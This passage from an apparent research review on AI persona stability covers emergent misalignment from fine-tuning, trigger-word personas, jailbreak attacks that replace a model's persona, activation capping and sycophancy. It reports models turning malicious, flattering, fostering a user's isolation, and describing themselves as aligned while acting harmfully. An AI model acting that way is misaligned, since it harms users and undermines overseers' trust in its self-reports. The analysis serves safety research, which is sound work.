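The trait account has a simple mechanism behind it. The smallest kind of low-rank adapter contains just two lists of numbers, a and b. If the adapter reads an activation h and adds its output to the same activation, the result is

h′ = h + (a · h) b

The list a determines how strongly the adapter responds to the text, and b determines what it adds. In the invented model used earlier, the flattery direction was u = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and one activation h was (2, 5, 1). Suppose training sets b to u and a to (0, 0.5, 0). Then a · h is 2.5, so the adapter adds 2.5u, which gives (3.5, 5, 3), the same result as steering at a strength of 2.5. If the middle number is close to 5 in every activation, the adapter adds nearly the same vector whatever the text is about. Beckmann and Butlin point out that fine-tuning is then literally equivalent to steering.

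Real fine-tuning can come close to this minimal case. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe how Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with an adapter of this size on a single weight matrix. The adapter may not have added a constant vector, since a · h could vary from text to text.

That variation could explain personas that appear only in response to a trigger. Suppose the number that a responds to is 5 when a certain word appears and 0 otherwise. The adapter then adds 2.5u when the word appears and nothing when it doesn't. Beckmann and Butlin cite a December 2025 finding by Betley, Cocola and colleagues that trigger words could suddenly shift fine-tuned models to "evil" behaviour. The shift may be sudden because the trigger is either present or absent, even though it looks like two characters sharing one model.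 Testing words that resemble the trigger to different degrees would show whether the behaviour itself can be partly present.

### Predicting what training will do

If fine-tuning works like steering, persona vectors should predict its effects. Chen and colleagues trained models on datasets that encouraged evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and on others that only contained mistakes. They measured how far training moved each model's activations along the persona vectors, and these shifts correlated strongly with the traits the trained models showed.

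They could also make predictions before training, by comparing the answers in the dataset with those the model would have given itself:

projection difference = (average projection of the dataset's answers) − (average projection of the model's own answers)

If a dataset's answers average 3.0 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 0.5, the projection difference is 2.5, and training on the dataset should make the model more sycophantic. Anthropic reports that this method worked on samples from a million real conversations with chatbots, where training on the samples with the highest projection difference for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models. The method also flagged samples that looked harmless to people and to another language model, such as some requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector.

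This is useful evidence that developers can treat traits as measurable quantities, but the quantity need not be a position on a smooth scale. It could equally be the log-odds of a sycophantic character, which is how Marks and colleagues interpret the result. They also note that the "evil" vector breaks down into smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so it may not represent a single trait.

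Training on a dataset containing only maths problems with wrong answers had the side effect of raising evil, sycophancy and hallucination together. Supporters of discrete types would expect several traits to change at once. But it is less clear which character would combine these traits, since fictional villains rarely both flatter people and make mistakes in maths.

Chen and colleagues also prevented unwanted changes by steering the model towards the bad trait during training and stopping afterwards. If the data would push the model 2.5 units towards evil and steering already supplies that shift, training has little left to change. This hardly affected performance on a general knowledge test, whereas steering against the trait after training made the model less capable. Inoculation prompting works in a similar way, because a request in the prompt accounts for the bad answer. The experiment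 doesn't favour the trait account or the character account, since steering could be supplying either the shift in the trait or the belief that the Assistant is bad.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten with the greatest effect on misalignment.

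The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The rise in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison.

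Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, had a similar effect. A version of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, was given high scores for bad answers. Its reasoning then sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the model probably drew on a character it had already learned. This result is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning selects an existing character.

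This isn't evidence for a single evil character, though. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and another concerns understatement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical answers, while those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention control or violations of privacy. No single feature produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the models. A type account would need either many bad characters or blends of a few, and blends at different strengths are what a trait account describes.

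In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On both accounts, the model learned about bad behaviour from human writing, so this finding doesn't favour either.

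### Sudden onset and easy return

As with prompts, a sudden change during training could reflect a switch between characters or a steady rise in log-odds, which looks abrupt when plotted as a probability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes reports of a "snap" into misalignment, names work by Turner and colleagues as the closest study of how it develops, and asks whether the effect is robust. Even a robust snap would be hard to interpret, since either explanation could account for it.

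Data from Wang and colleagues show how this could happen. They trained models on sets of 6,000 answers, mixing correct and incorrect ones in different proportions. Misalignment appeared in their tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. Suppose the log-odds of a malicious reply rise from −9 to −6. That is a third of the way to an even chance, but the rate of malicious replies rises only from 0.01% to 0.25%, which a test with a few hundred replies could easily miss. A gradual internal change could therefore precede an apparently sudden change in behaviour.

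Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. If the evil persona is a basin that the model tends to stay in, a little training is enough to move it out.

The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Its general malice had largely disappeared, but more of its tendency to write insecure code remained. This is easier to explain if the two are separate dispositions that happened to increase together than if they are parts of one character.

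### Whether harmful datasets lead to the same place

The case for an evil persona relies on different kinds of harmful training having the same effect. Soligo and colleagues found that the misalignment directions in different models had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a wider range of datasets. One featured an assistant with unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but contained no harmful advice. They also rewrote some conversations as code while keeping the content. The table gives average cosine similarities.

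| Model | Training datasets compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
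| Qwen 2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The similarity seems to depend at least as much on the format as on the harm. Training on bad medical advice has more in common with training on a taste for bad music than with training on the same medical advice written in code. Changing the format also reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. Training on insecure code, which started this line of research, changes the model in an entirely different way. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment increased.

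This seems to conflict with the OpenAI result, in which the toxic persona feature became more active whatever the dataset. Both results can hold if that feature is only a small part of each change. For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have the same first component, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1. Models could all become a little more "toxic" while changing in mostly unrelated ways. If so, it is too strong to say that they converge on one region, at least once datasets in different formats are included.

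Li and colleagues also tested how evenly misalignment spreads. They collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way, and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure each prompt's distance from the average training prompt. After training, closer prompts drew more evil replies, with a rank correlation between distance and evil that averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. There was almost no relationship before training, and models that they had only told to be evil showed no such trend either.

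A model that had switched to an evil character should presumably behave like one told to play it. The fine-tuned model behaves differently, which supports the situational view that misbehaviour depends on how closely a situation resembles the one in training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that they could use activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

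The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts any single reply, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer where the relationship was strongest. The mixture formula is consistent with the result, because P(c | x) allows the evil character to be more likely in some conversations than in others. But a character that appears mostly near its training data is less useful for predicting behaviour in new situations than one that appears everywhere.

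### Harmful models that describe themselves as good

A change of character should affect how a model describes itself as well as how it behaves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it resembled a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI.

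The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet the versions trained on bad security and legal advice were among the most harmful. Each gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts for over 90% of 350 questions.

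These results may look like two distinct types only because the question allowed just two answers. When the researchers used a scale from 0 (fully aligned) to 1 (fully misaligned), the versions that had called themselves aligned scored 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model, so their self-descriptions had moved part of the way towards misalignment.

Supporters of types could say that some datasets produce an open villain and others a villain who lies. A lying villain would explain how the version fine-tuned on insecure code judged its own replies. Shown one of them beside an alternative, it picked its own as more typical 97% of the time when the reply was harmless, but only 14% when the reply was very harmful. A preliminary analysis of the activations fits a trait account better, because the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles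 in every version. If that result holds up, a developer could change either without much affecting the other, and asking a model whether it is misaligned would be a poor safety check.

### Training a model to claim consciousness

After Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on 600 examples of a model claiming to be conscious, the models showed a broad set of new attitudes, which is good evidence that dispositions can be linked. But according to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. The models also remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks, so the new attitudes were added to the assistant persona without replacing it.

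Weckauff and colleagues used the same 600 examples to train models to claim consciousness, either before or after harmful training. Models trained to make the claim first later rated themselves as more misaligned, but behaved about as harmfully as they would have without it. Training models to make the claim afterwards reduced both harmful behaviour and self-reported misalignment. Examples in which the assistant denied being conscious reduced harmful behaviour by a similar amount, so the claim itself probably didn't cause that reduction. Both datasets reinforced the model's role as an AI assistant, which may have been enough to make its behaviour less harmful.

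### Persona-model collapse

Both accounts of emergent misalignment concern the Assistant, and neither gives much reason to expect changes in how a model plays other people. Costa and Vicente found such changes. They gave models 100 roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and had them answer 30 questions about moral values ten times each in every role, on a scale from 0 to 5.

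GPT-4o's role-played answers became more extreme after it was trained on insecure code. It gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. On a Big Five questionnaire, the share of extreme answers rose from about 30% to 60% after training on insecure code and fell slightly after training on secure code.

The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measured repeatability as 1 divided by the average standard deviation across repetitions. It fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but also by 60% after secure code, so most of the loss is a general effect of fine-tuning. Answers that varied after secure code usually moved by one point, while large swings were much more common after insecure code. In GPT-4o, the ten answers to a single question differed by at least four points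 in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

The erratic answers seem to come from playing the roles rather than from general damage to the model. The researchers found no clear loss of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no errors when asked to look up numbers in a table and reply in the same format.

To look for a cause, Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3 235B's activations for 1,000 roles and calculated how many directions the differences among them effectively used:

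participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If three directions have equal variance, the ratio is 3. If their variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one line. In the final layer, insecure code reduced the ratio by 10.5%, about seven percentage points more than secure code did.

Adding the same vector to every role would leave this ratio unchanged, because the distances between roles would stay the same. A simple shift along a trait therefore can't explain the result. A change in which character plays the Assistant can't explain it either, because that shouldn't affect the Himalayan tour guide. Costa and Vicente propose that the model has partly lost its ability to tell characters apart, which they call persona-model collapse.

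The behavioural evidence for this is fairly strong, but the internal evidence is weak. The two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point when averaged over all 94 layers, and each kind was run only once. Qwen3's coherence score also fell by about half after either kind of training, so it may not be the best model for finding subtle changes.

Another of their results is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches a model to a villain character. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Without a role, most models trained on insecure code rated those values highly, along with nearly everything else on the questionnaire. Collapse also makes types harder to identify, because answers that pile up at both ends of a scale look like two separate groups. Here the answers piled up because 100 different characters lost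 nuance.

### Sycophancy and character training

Developers also change personas without using harmful data. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model more sycophantic. Anthropic notes that training on human feedback can have this effect, presumably because people like to hear that they are right. Users complained about the flattery, which is easy to notice, but the update could also have changed the model's honesty or caution less visibly. Researchers would have to compare many traits before and after the update to tell whether the model had become a more flattering version of the same assistant or a different sort of character.

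In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for deliberate changes. They gave three small models 11 personas, including sarcastic, remorseful, loving and misaligned ones. For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions in that character, and the small models were trained to favour its answers over their own. The small models then generated 10,000 reflections on their new character and 2,000 conversations with themselves, and were trained on those too.

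Maiya and colleagues measured the effect without relying on the model's description of itself. They offered the model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without saying which, and a second model inferred its choice from the reply. They used 25,000 of these comparisons to give each trait a chess-style rating. Training strengthened the desired traits and weakened their opposites, even though the statements described only what the character should be like. A trait account predicts this directly, because opposites are two ends of one scale.

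The ratings also became more alike across models after training on the loving persona, with the average rank correlation between the three models rising from 0.44 to 0.87. All three were trained to follow the same statements and copy the same teacher, so the increase isn't strong evidence that they adopted a common character. Three models moving to the same position on a set of scales would produce the same figure.

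Two of the personas are more informative because they are similar. The loving persona deeply loves all living beings, while the "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. Training on either one made Llama 3.1 8B less arrogant, but the loving version became more gentle and contemplative, and the flourishing version became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic. If training could select only one caring character, both sets of statements should have led to it.

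## How firmly a persona holds under pressure and in long conversations

A trained persona may still give way under pressure from a user. How it gives way tests whether personas form basins, as Beckmann and Butlin propose. A model in a basin should stay there under light pressure, and if strong pressure moves it into another basin, it should remain there after the pressure ends. If a persona is instead a position on a continuous scale, it should shift as the pressure increases and shift back as the pressure eases.

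Two invented rules make the difference exact. Let x be the model's position, with 1 for the Assistant, and let the push be negative when the conversation pulls the model away. If the model has a single resting point, its position might change at each moment in proportion to

(1 − x) + push

If it has two basins, the change might be in proportion to

x − x³ + push

Under both rules, the model settles where the change is zero. Under the first, a steady push of −0.3 moves it to 0.7, and a push of −0.4 moves it to 0.6. Under the second, a push of −0.3 moves it only to 0.79. But x − x³ never exceeds about 0.385 while x is positive, so a push of −0.4 moves the model to −1.16. When the push ends, the first model returns to 1, while the second settles at −1, which represents a different character, and stays there.

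Both models return to 1 after a push of −0.3, so an assistant's recovery of its usual manner after a mild disturbance is not evidence of a basin. The evidence would have to be a threshold or a failure to return.

### Drift in ordinary conversations

Persona drift is movement away from the default persona during a conversation. Lu and colleagues tracked it along the Assistant Axis, the direction that runs from other roles to the default assistant. They tested four kinds of conversation, covering coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics apiece. Three frontier models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) each played these users, producing 100 conversations of up to 15 turns per kind and model. The assistant had no system prompt.

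Gemma, Qwen and Llama moved only slightly along the axis in conversations about code or writing, but much further towards its other end in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models with each of the three simulated users, so the drift is unlikely to come from one simulator's habits, though real people might behave differently. None of the simulated users was trying to break the assistant's persona. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona.

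The average positions fell gradually from turn to turn, which looks like movement along a scale. But averaging could again hide a sudden jump that comes at a different turn in each conversation. The single conversations that Lu and colleagues plot are more informative, and in several of them the position also declined slowly. In one, a user confided in Qwen and withdrew from other people, and Qwen moved gradually away from the Assistant until it promised to be the user's companion forever. A few chosen examples can't establish the general pattern, but a trait account would predict these slow declines.

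The researchers also tested what determines a model's position at a given moment. They converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used the embeddings to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Replies to requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits tended to fall near the Assistant. Replies to emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice and demands that the model describe its inner experience tended to fall far from it.

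Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, the persona doesn't persist on its own. A model in a basin should tend to stay there, so its position when answering the same coding question should be different after an hour of coding than after an hour of discussing grief.

Lu and colleagues themselves point out that this inference has a weakness, because the user's message depends on the conversation so far. Someone whose chatbot has started to talk like an oracle will ask it the kind of question people ask oracles. The latest message then contains information about the model's previous position, so a prediction based on the message reflects the influence of both.

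Pooling different kinds of conversation creates a second problem. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of replies from coding and therapy-like conversations, with positions that vary around 10 and 4 respectively and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The difference between the groups contributes 9 to the variance, and the variation within them contributes 1. A program that could identify only the kind of conversation would therefore predict position with an R² of 0.9, but it would predict almost none of the change from one reply to the next, because that change would be random. These figures would be the same if every model had settled into its position on the first turn and stayed there. The 15,000 messages that Lu and colleagues analysed for each model came from all four kinds of conversation, so pooling probably explains some of their result.

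A more direct analysis would include the previous position in the prediction:

position now = a × (previous position) + b × (effect of the latest message) + chance

If a were close to 0, the persona's earlier state would have almost no effect on its current state, and if a were close to 1, the persona would tend to persist. Researchers could control for users' reactions to the model by inserting the same message into conversations with different histories and comparing the replies.

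### Attacks and the way back

Deliberate attacks move a model away from its persona much faster than conversation does. Lu and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt designed to replace the model's persona, covering 44 categories of harm. The models gave harmful replies to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without the attack, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with it.

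Figures like these show that one prompt was usually enough to move a model out of its default persona, so the persona can't be hard to leave in every sense. It could still be a basin, because people write such prompts to push as hard as possible, and a large enough push moves a system out of a basin. To find a threshold, researchers would need to test weak and moderate versions of the same attack and see whether harmful replies stay rare up to some strength and then become common.

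A model's behaviour after it leaves the Assistant persona depends on which persona it moves to. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between distance from the Assistant and harmful answers, so distance explains only 15–27% of the variance. Their angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant but differed in harmfulness. Models near the Assistant's end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers. That end therefore looks like a fairly uniform region, as a basin would be, but the rest of the axis doesn't look like a single second basin.

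Lu and colleagues describe one attack in which the Assistant persona came back. Giving Qwen 3 32B a criminal character at the start of a conversation lowered its position. Questions about the character's background lowered it further, but requests for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor might do research, raised it. Enough of these requests returned Qwen to the Assistant's usual range. It had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it then refused the next one in half of the repetitions. The researchers take this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor".

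That reading is generous, because an attractor draws a system back after the pushing stops, and here the user's practical questions pushed the model towards the Assistant. The model may simply have been responding to those questions.

In half of the repetitions, Qwen still complied with harmful requests even though its position on the axis had returned to normal. An unattacked model complies less than 5% of the time, although the comparison is rough because the questions were different. Something the axis doesn't measure must have carried over from the earlier turns. It could be a lingering character, or only the original instruction, which was still in the conversation.

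### Activation capping

Instead of waiting for a model to come back, a developer can stop it from leaving. Activation capping, the method that Lu and colleagues devised for this, sets a floor under the model's position on the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the floor. If the projection is above τ, the smaller of the two numbers in the bracket is 0 and h doesn't change. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

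Take an invented model whose activations have three numbers, with v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and τ = 5.6. An activation of (2, 5, 1) has a projection of

(2 × 0.8) + (5 × 0.6) + (1 × 0) = 4.6

which is 1 short of the floor. The rule therefore adds v once, giving (2.8, 5.6, 1), whose projection is 5.6. An activation of (5, 5, 1) has a projection of 7, so the rule leaves it alone. Ordinary steering would have moved both.

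Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80, all in the middle or later part of each model. This reduced harmful replies to the attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. If the attacks' success rates before capping were in the range given above, roughly 26–35% would still have succeeded.

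The cap also reduced drift when the researchers replayed several conversations with the same user messages. Qwen had originally told a user who was losing touch with reality that they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind, but it hedged with the cap on. With the isolated user, it still offered comfort but suggested talking to other people.

These results show that position on the axis affects behaviour, which both sides can accept. The level of the best floor does slightly more to distinguish the two views. The floor that worked best was close to the Assistant's own average, so the cap must often act on quite ordinary replies. If the Assistant were a basin with an edge, a floor just inside the edge should be enough, and replies safely within it could be left alone. The result fits a scale on which each step away from the Assistant adds some risk, though Lu and colleagues compared only four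 floors.

The cap stayed on throughout each replay, so these experiments don't show whether the model would have remained the Assistant without it. Switching the cap off halfway through a conversation would be an easy way to test this.

### What carries a persona from one turn to the next

Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments to find out what in the model sustains a persona when it persists across a conversation. Both used a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which Qwen 3 32B gradually becomes Aura, the character who claims to be conscious.

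In the first, they applied the cap only while Qwen was writing its replies, and those replies stayed near the Assistant. But while Qwen was reading the user's messages, its position was almost the same as in the uncapped conversation, in which it had become Aura. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns, which would mean that its own persona is active only while it writes.

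Qwen leaves the region whenever the user speaks and must return to it for every reply, which does not fit well with the picture of a ball resting in a valley.

As a model processes text, it stores numbers (called keys and values) for each piece and looks them up when it produces later text. In a second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin shifted the numbers stored for Qwen's own earlier replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis in layers 32 to 47, without changing the transcript. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it.

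They also asked twelve questions about experience, morality and safety, collected ten answers to each, and had another model score the answers from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (Aura). The edit reduced the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

So the model does have a memory of its persona beyond the text of the conversation. This is the best evidence so far that personas persist, and it qualifies the claim that only the latest message matters. But this memory doesn't require basins, because a model could retrieve its earlier position on a continuous scale and start the next reply from there.

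The same edit changed the name completely but the attitudes only partly, with the attitude score falling by about 60%. Because a name has to be one thing or another, the partial change in attitudes is the more useful evidence, and it points towards a continuous trait. It could also come from a mixture of answers, some fully Aura and others fully Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin call the experiments preliminary and used only one size of edit. Repeating the second experiment with edits of 5%, 10% and 20% would show whether the attitudes change gradually.

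Personas that a developer assigns in a system prompt may fade for a different reason. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes this to "attention decay", meaning that the model pays less attention to the prompt as the conversation grows, so the prompt does less to maintain the persona.

### Recovering from a harmful persona

Beckmann and Butlin argue that the evil persona is sticky, in that a model which has entered the evil region during a conversation is difficult to steer back. Their case relies on experiments by Berczi and colleagues, which they cite under the name of one co-author, Ududec. But in the relevant experiment, Berczi and colleagues created the persona by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on harmless facts about Hitler, and used the conversation only to try to remove it.

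Researchers tried to counter a model's trained Hitler persona by filling the context with questions and answers in which the speaker is plainly an AI, for example one that doesn't wear glasses because it has no body. After two passes through the training data, the model claimed to be Hitler in 71% of replies, and the counter-evidence recovered 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it made the claim in 99% of replies, and the same counter-evidence recovered only 14%.

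The persona had become harder to reverse, but a steady accumulation of evidence would produce much the same pattern without any basin. If one model starts at a probability of 71% and another at 99%, their log-odds are about 0.9 and 4.6. Counter-evidence that subtracts 3 from each would lower the first model to −2.1, or 11%, and the second to 1.6, or 83%. The second model keeps most of the persona only because it started with higher odds. Berczi and colleagues likewise explain their result as a shift in the model's starting odds.

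How hard the persona was to dislodge also depended on the format of the counter-evidence. The researchers trained another version of the model to answer as Hitler only when the question carried certain formatting markers. Counter-evidence with the same markers reduced the persona from 60% of replies to none, while counter-evidence without them raised it to 72%. If the model had an evil character that it resisted leaving, its resistance shouldn't vary so much with format. The result looks more like the if-then profile of the situational view, in which different cues produce different behaviour.

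Further training can remove a harmful persona even when conversation can't. Wang and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning on harmless examples was enough to realign their misaligned GPT-4o. A harmful persona may therefore be very sticky for a user in the middle of a conversation but not for a developer who controls the weights.

### Models left to talk to themselves

Another way to look for basins is to remove the user and see where a model's conversations end up. If conversations that start from different topics all end up in the same place, that place is privileged in Beckmann and Butlin's sense.

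In the best-known example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk to each other tended towards what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that this happened in more than 90% of the conversations. The copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, then to exchanging symbols with hardly any words.

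A basin, meaning a distinct second character that conversations settle into, would explain why open-ended conversations between two copies of a model so regularly end in bliss. Another proposed explanation is a feedback loop acting on a single trait, with no second character. If each copy returns its partner's warmth slightly intensified, say by 10% a turn, a faint tendency grows more than seventeenfold in 30 turns (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17.4). Interrupting the conversation with a mundane practical question would distinguish the two explanations. The model should calm down quickly if its warmth had merely been amplified, but drift back to bliss afterwards if it was in a basin.

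Ko and Geiping looked for such endpoints more systematically. They had copies of the same model debate 20 topics, from zoos to the corporate tax rate, usually for 20 turns. They used a separate program to turn each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for each topic. Each model's final replies seemed to cluster in a separate region. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

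They measured the separation between regions as

score = (average squared distance from the model's endpoints to those of its nearest rival) / (spread of the model's own endpoints)

where the spread is the average squared distance from the endpoints to their centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret any value above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from the nearest one.

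A value above 1 is guaranteed, however. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Dividing by the first spread gives

score = 1 + (rival's spread + squared distance between centres) / (own spread)

Four of the eight models scored below 2, the score two models would get if their endpoints had the same centre and spread. A score can be low because the other model's endpoints are tightly packed, so these scores don't show that the regions overlap, but they can't establish a gap between them either.

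Other results from the same study suggest broad, loose regions. Grouping the endpoints by model scored 0.066 on a standard measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1. A basin should also bring replies on different topics closer together, but in five of the eight models they were further apart at the end than at the start.

Even perfectly separate regions would only distinguish Claude from Gemini. They wouldn't show whether Claude's own personas form separate basins. Testing that would mean starting the same model from many different characters and checking whether its conversations end in a few distinct places.

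Ko and Geiping's debates between different models are more informative about pressure. They measured how far each model's final reply had moved from where it ended up when debating a copy of itself towards where its partner usually ended up. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way on average and GPT-4.1 nano 67%. For every model, at least 98% of endpoints fell between those two positions. If models had to be pushed over a boundary between types, most endpoints should lie near one end or the other. The models seem to yield by degrees, some more readily than others. However, the measurements use embeddings of the debate text rather than the models' activations, and a reply that answers an opponent will take up some of the opponent's language.

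### The return-path test

Most of these studies push a model and record how far it moves, but a basin differs from a scale in what happens when the push is removed. The table applies the two invented rules from the beginning of the section to a push that grows slowly and then shrinks.

| Push away from the Assistant | One resting point, push growing | One resting point, push shrinking | Two basins, push growing | Two basins, push shrinking |
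|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.88 | −1.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.79 | −1.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

With one resting point, the model returns along the same path. With two basins, its position at a push of 0.2 depends on whether it has already crossed into the other basin, and bringing it back would take a push of more than 0.385 in the opposite direction. Physicists call this dependence on the path hysteresis.

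No published study appears to have run this test on a persona. The closest design concerns factual answers. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user argue for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with growing insistence, and then take it back. The measure was how much probability the model still gave the wrong answer:

gap = P(wrong answer after recovery) − P(wrong answer with no pressure)

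Seven small open models each answered 500 questions from each of two collections, giving 14 model-collection pairs. The gap from normal results often remained large after attempts to undo the user's pressure. For Mistral 7B on the harder collection, it was 0.66 after the user asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure. Only two or three of the 14 pairs returned to normal in each of three other conditions: the user admitted the mistake, a system message told the model to disregard the pressure, or the model had to check its own answer. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored 11 pairs, and deleting the part that contained the pressure restored all 14.

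Shnaidman calls the remaining gap "sycophancy hysteresis", but it differs slightly from the kind in the table because the pressure never really stopped. Although the user had withdrawn the claim, it was still in the context, where the model could read it. When Shnaidman removed the pressured turns a few at a time, recovery improved with each removal and was complete only when all of them were gone.

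The same difficulty would affect a test of personas. A model whose weights haven't changed has no memory outside the context, so deleting the whole conversation will always bring back the default persona. But keeping the conversation also keeps the pressure applied in it.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an accident with a real assistant that came closer to a clean test. An agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and exchanged messages with its user on Discord, began one day to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had been including Paul's description in the system prompt when a session started but omitting it when the session resumed, although the conversation history was intact.

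Fraile Navarro recreated the fault with a series of automated status checks followed by a message from the user. When the description was present throughout, all 20 sessions went normally. When it was missing from the resumed turns, 37 of 40 failed, typically because the model ignored the message or treated it as meant for somebody else called Paul. One status check was as disruptive as fifteen. Restoring the description brought Paul back in all ten sessions where this was tested. In five more sessions, the description was removed and then restored within one conversation, and Paul disappeared and returned each time.

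In the results so far, the persona shifts in whichever direction it is pushed. But Fraile Navarro also ran 20 sessions in which Paul had a proper conversation with a person before the description disappeared, and the model kept its identity as Paul in all of them. The outcome depended on what had come before, even though the description was equally absent, as it would if there were two basins. The same would happen if the model were simply weighing evidence, since a warm exchange with Paul is better evidence for Paul than a status check is.

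Some apparent recoveries were also incomplete. In a follow-up, 18 agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them, but only one of them answered as Paul when asked who was speaking. All 17 agents that had kept the description answered as Paul. A return-path test that scored only the manner of the replies would have counted all 18 as recovered.

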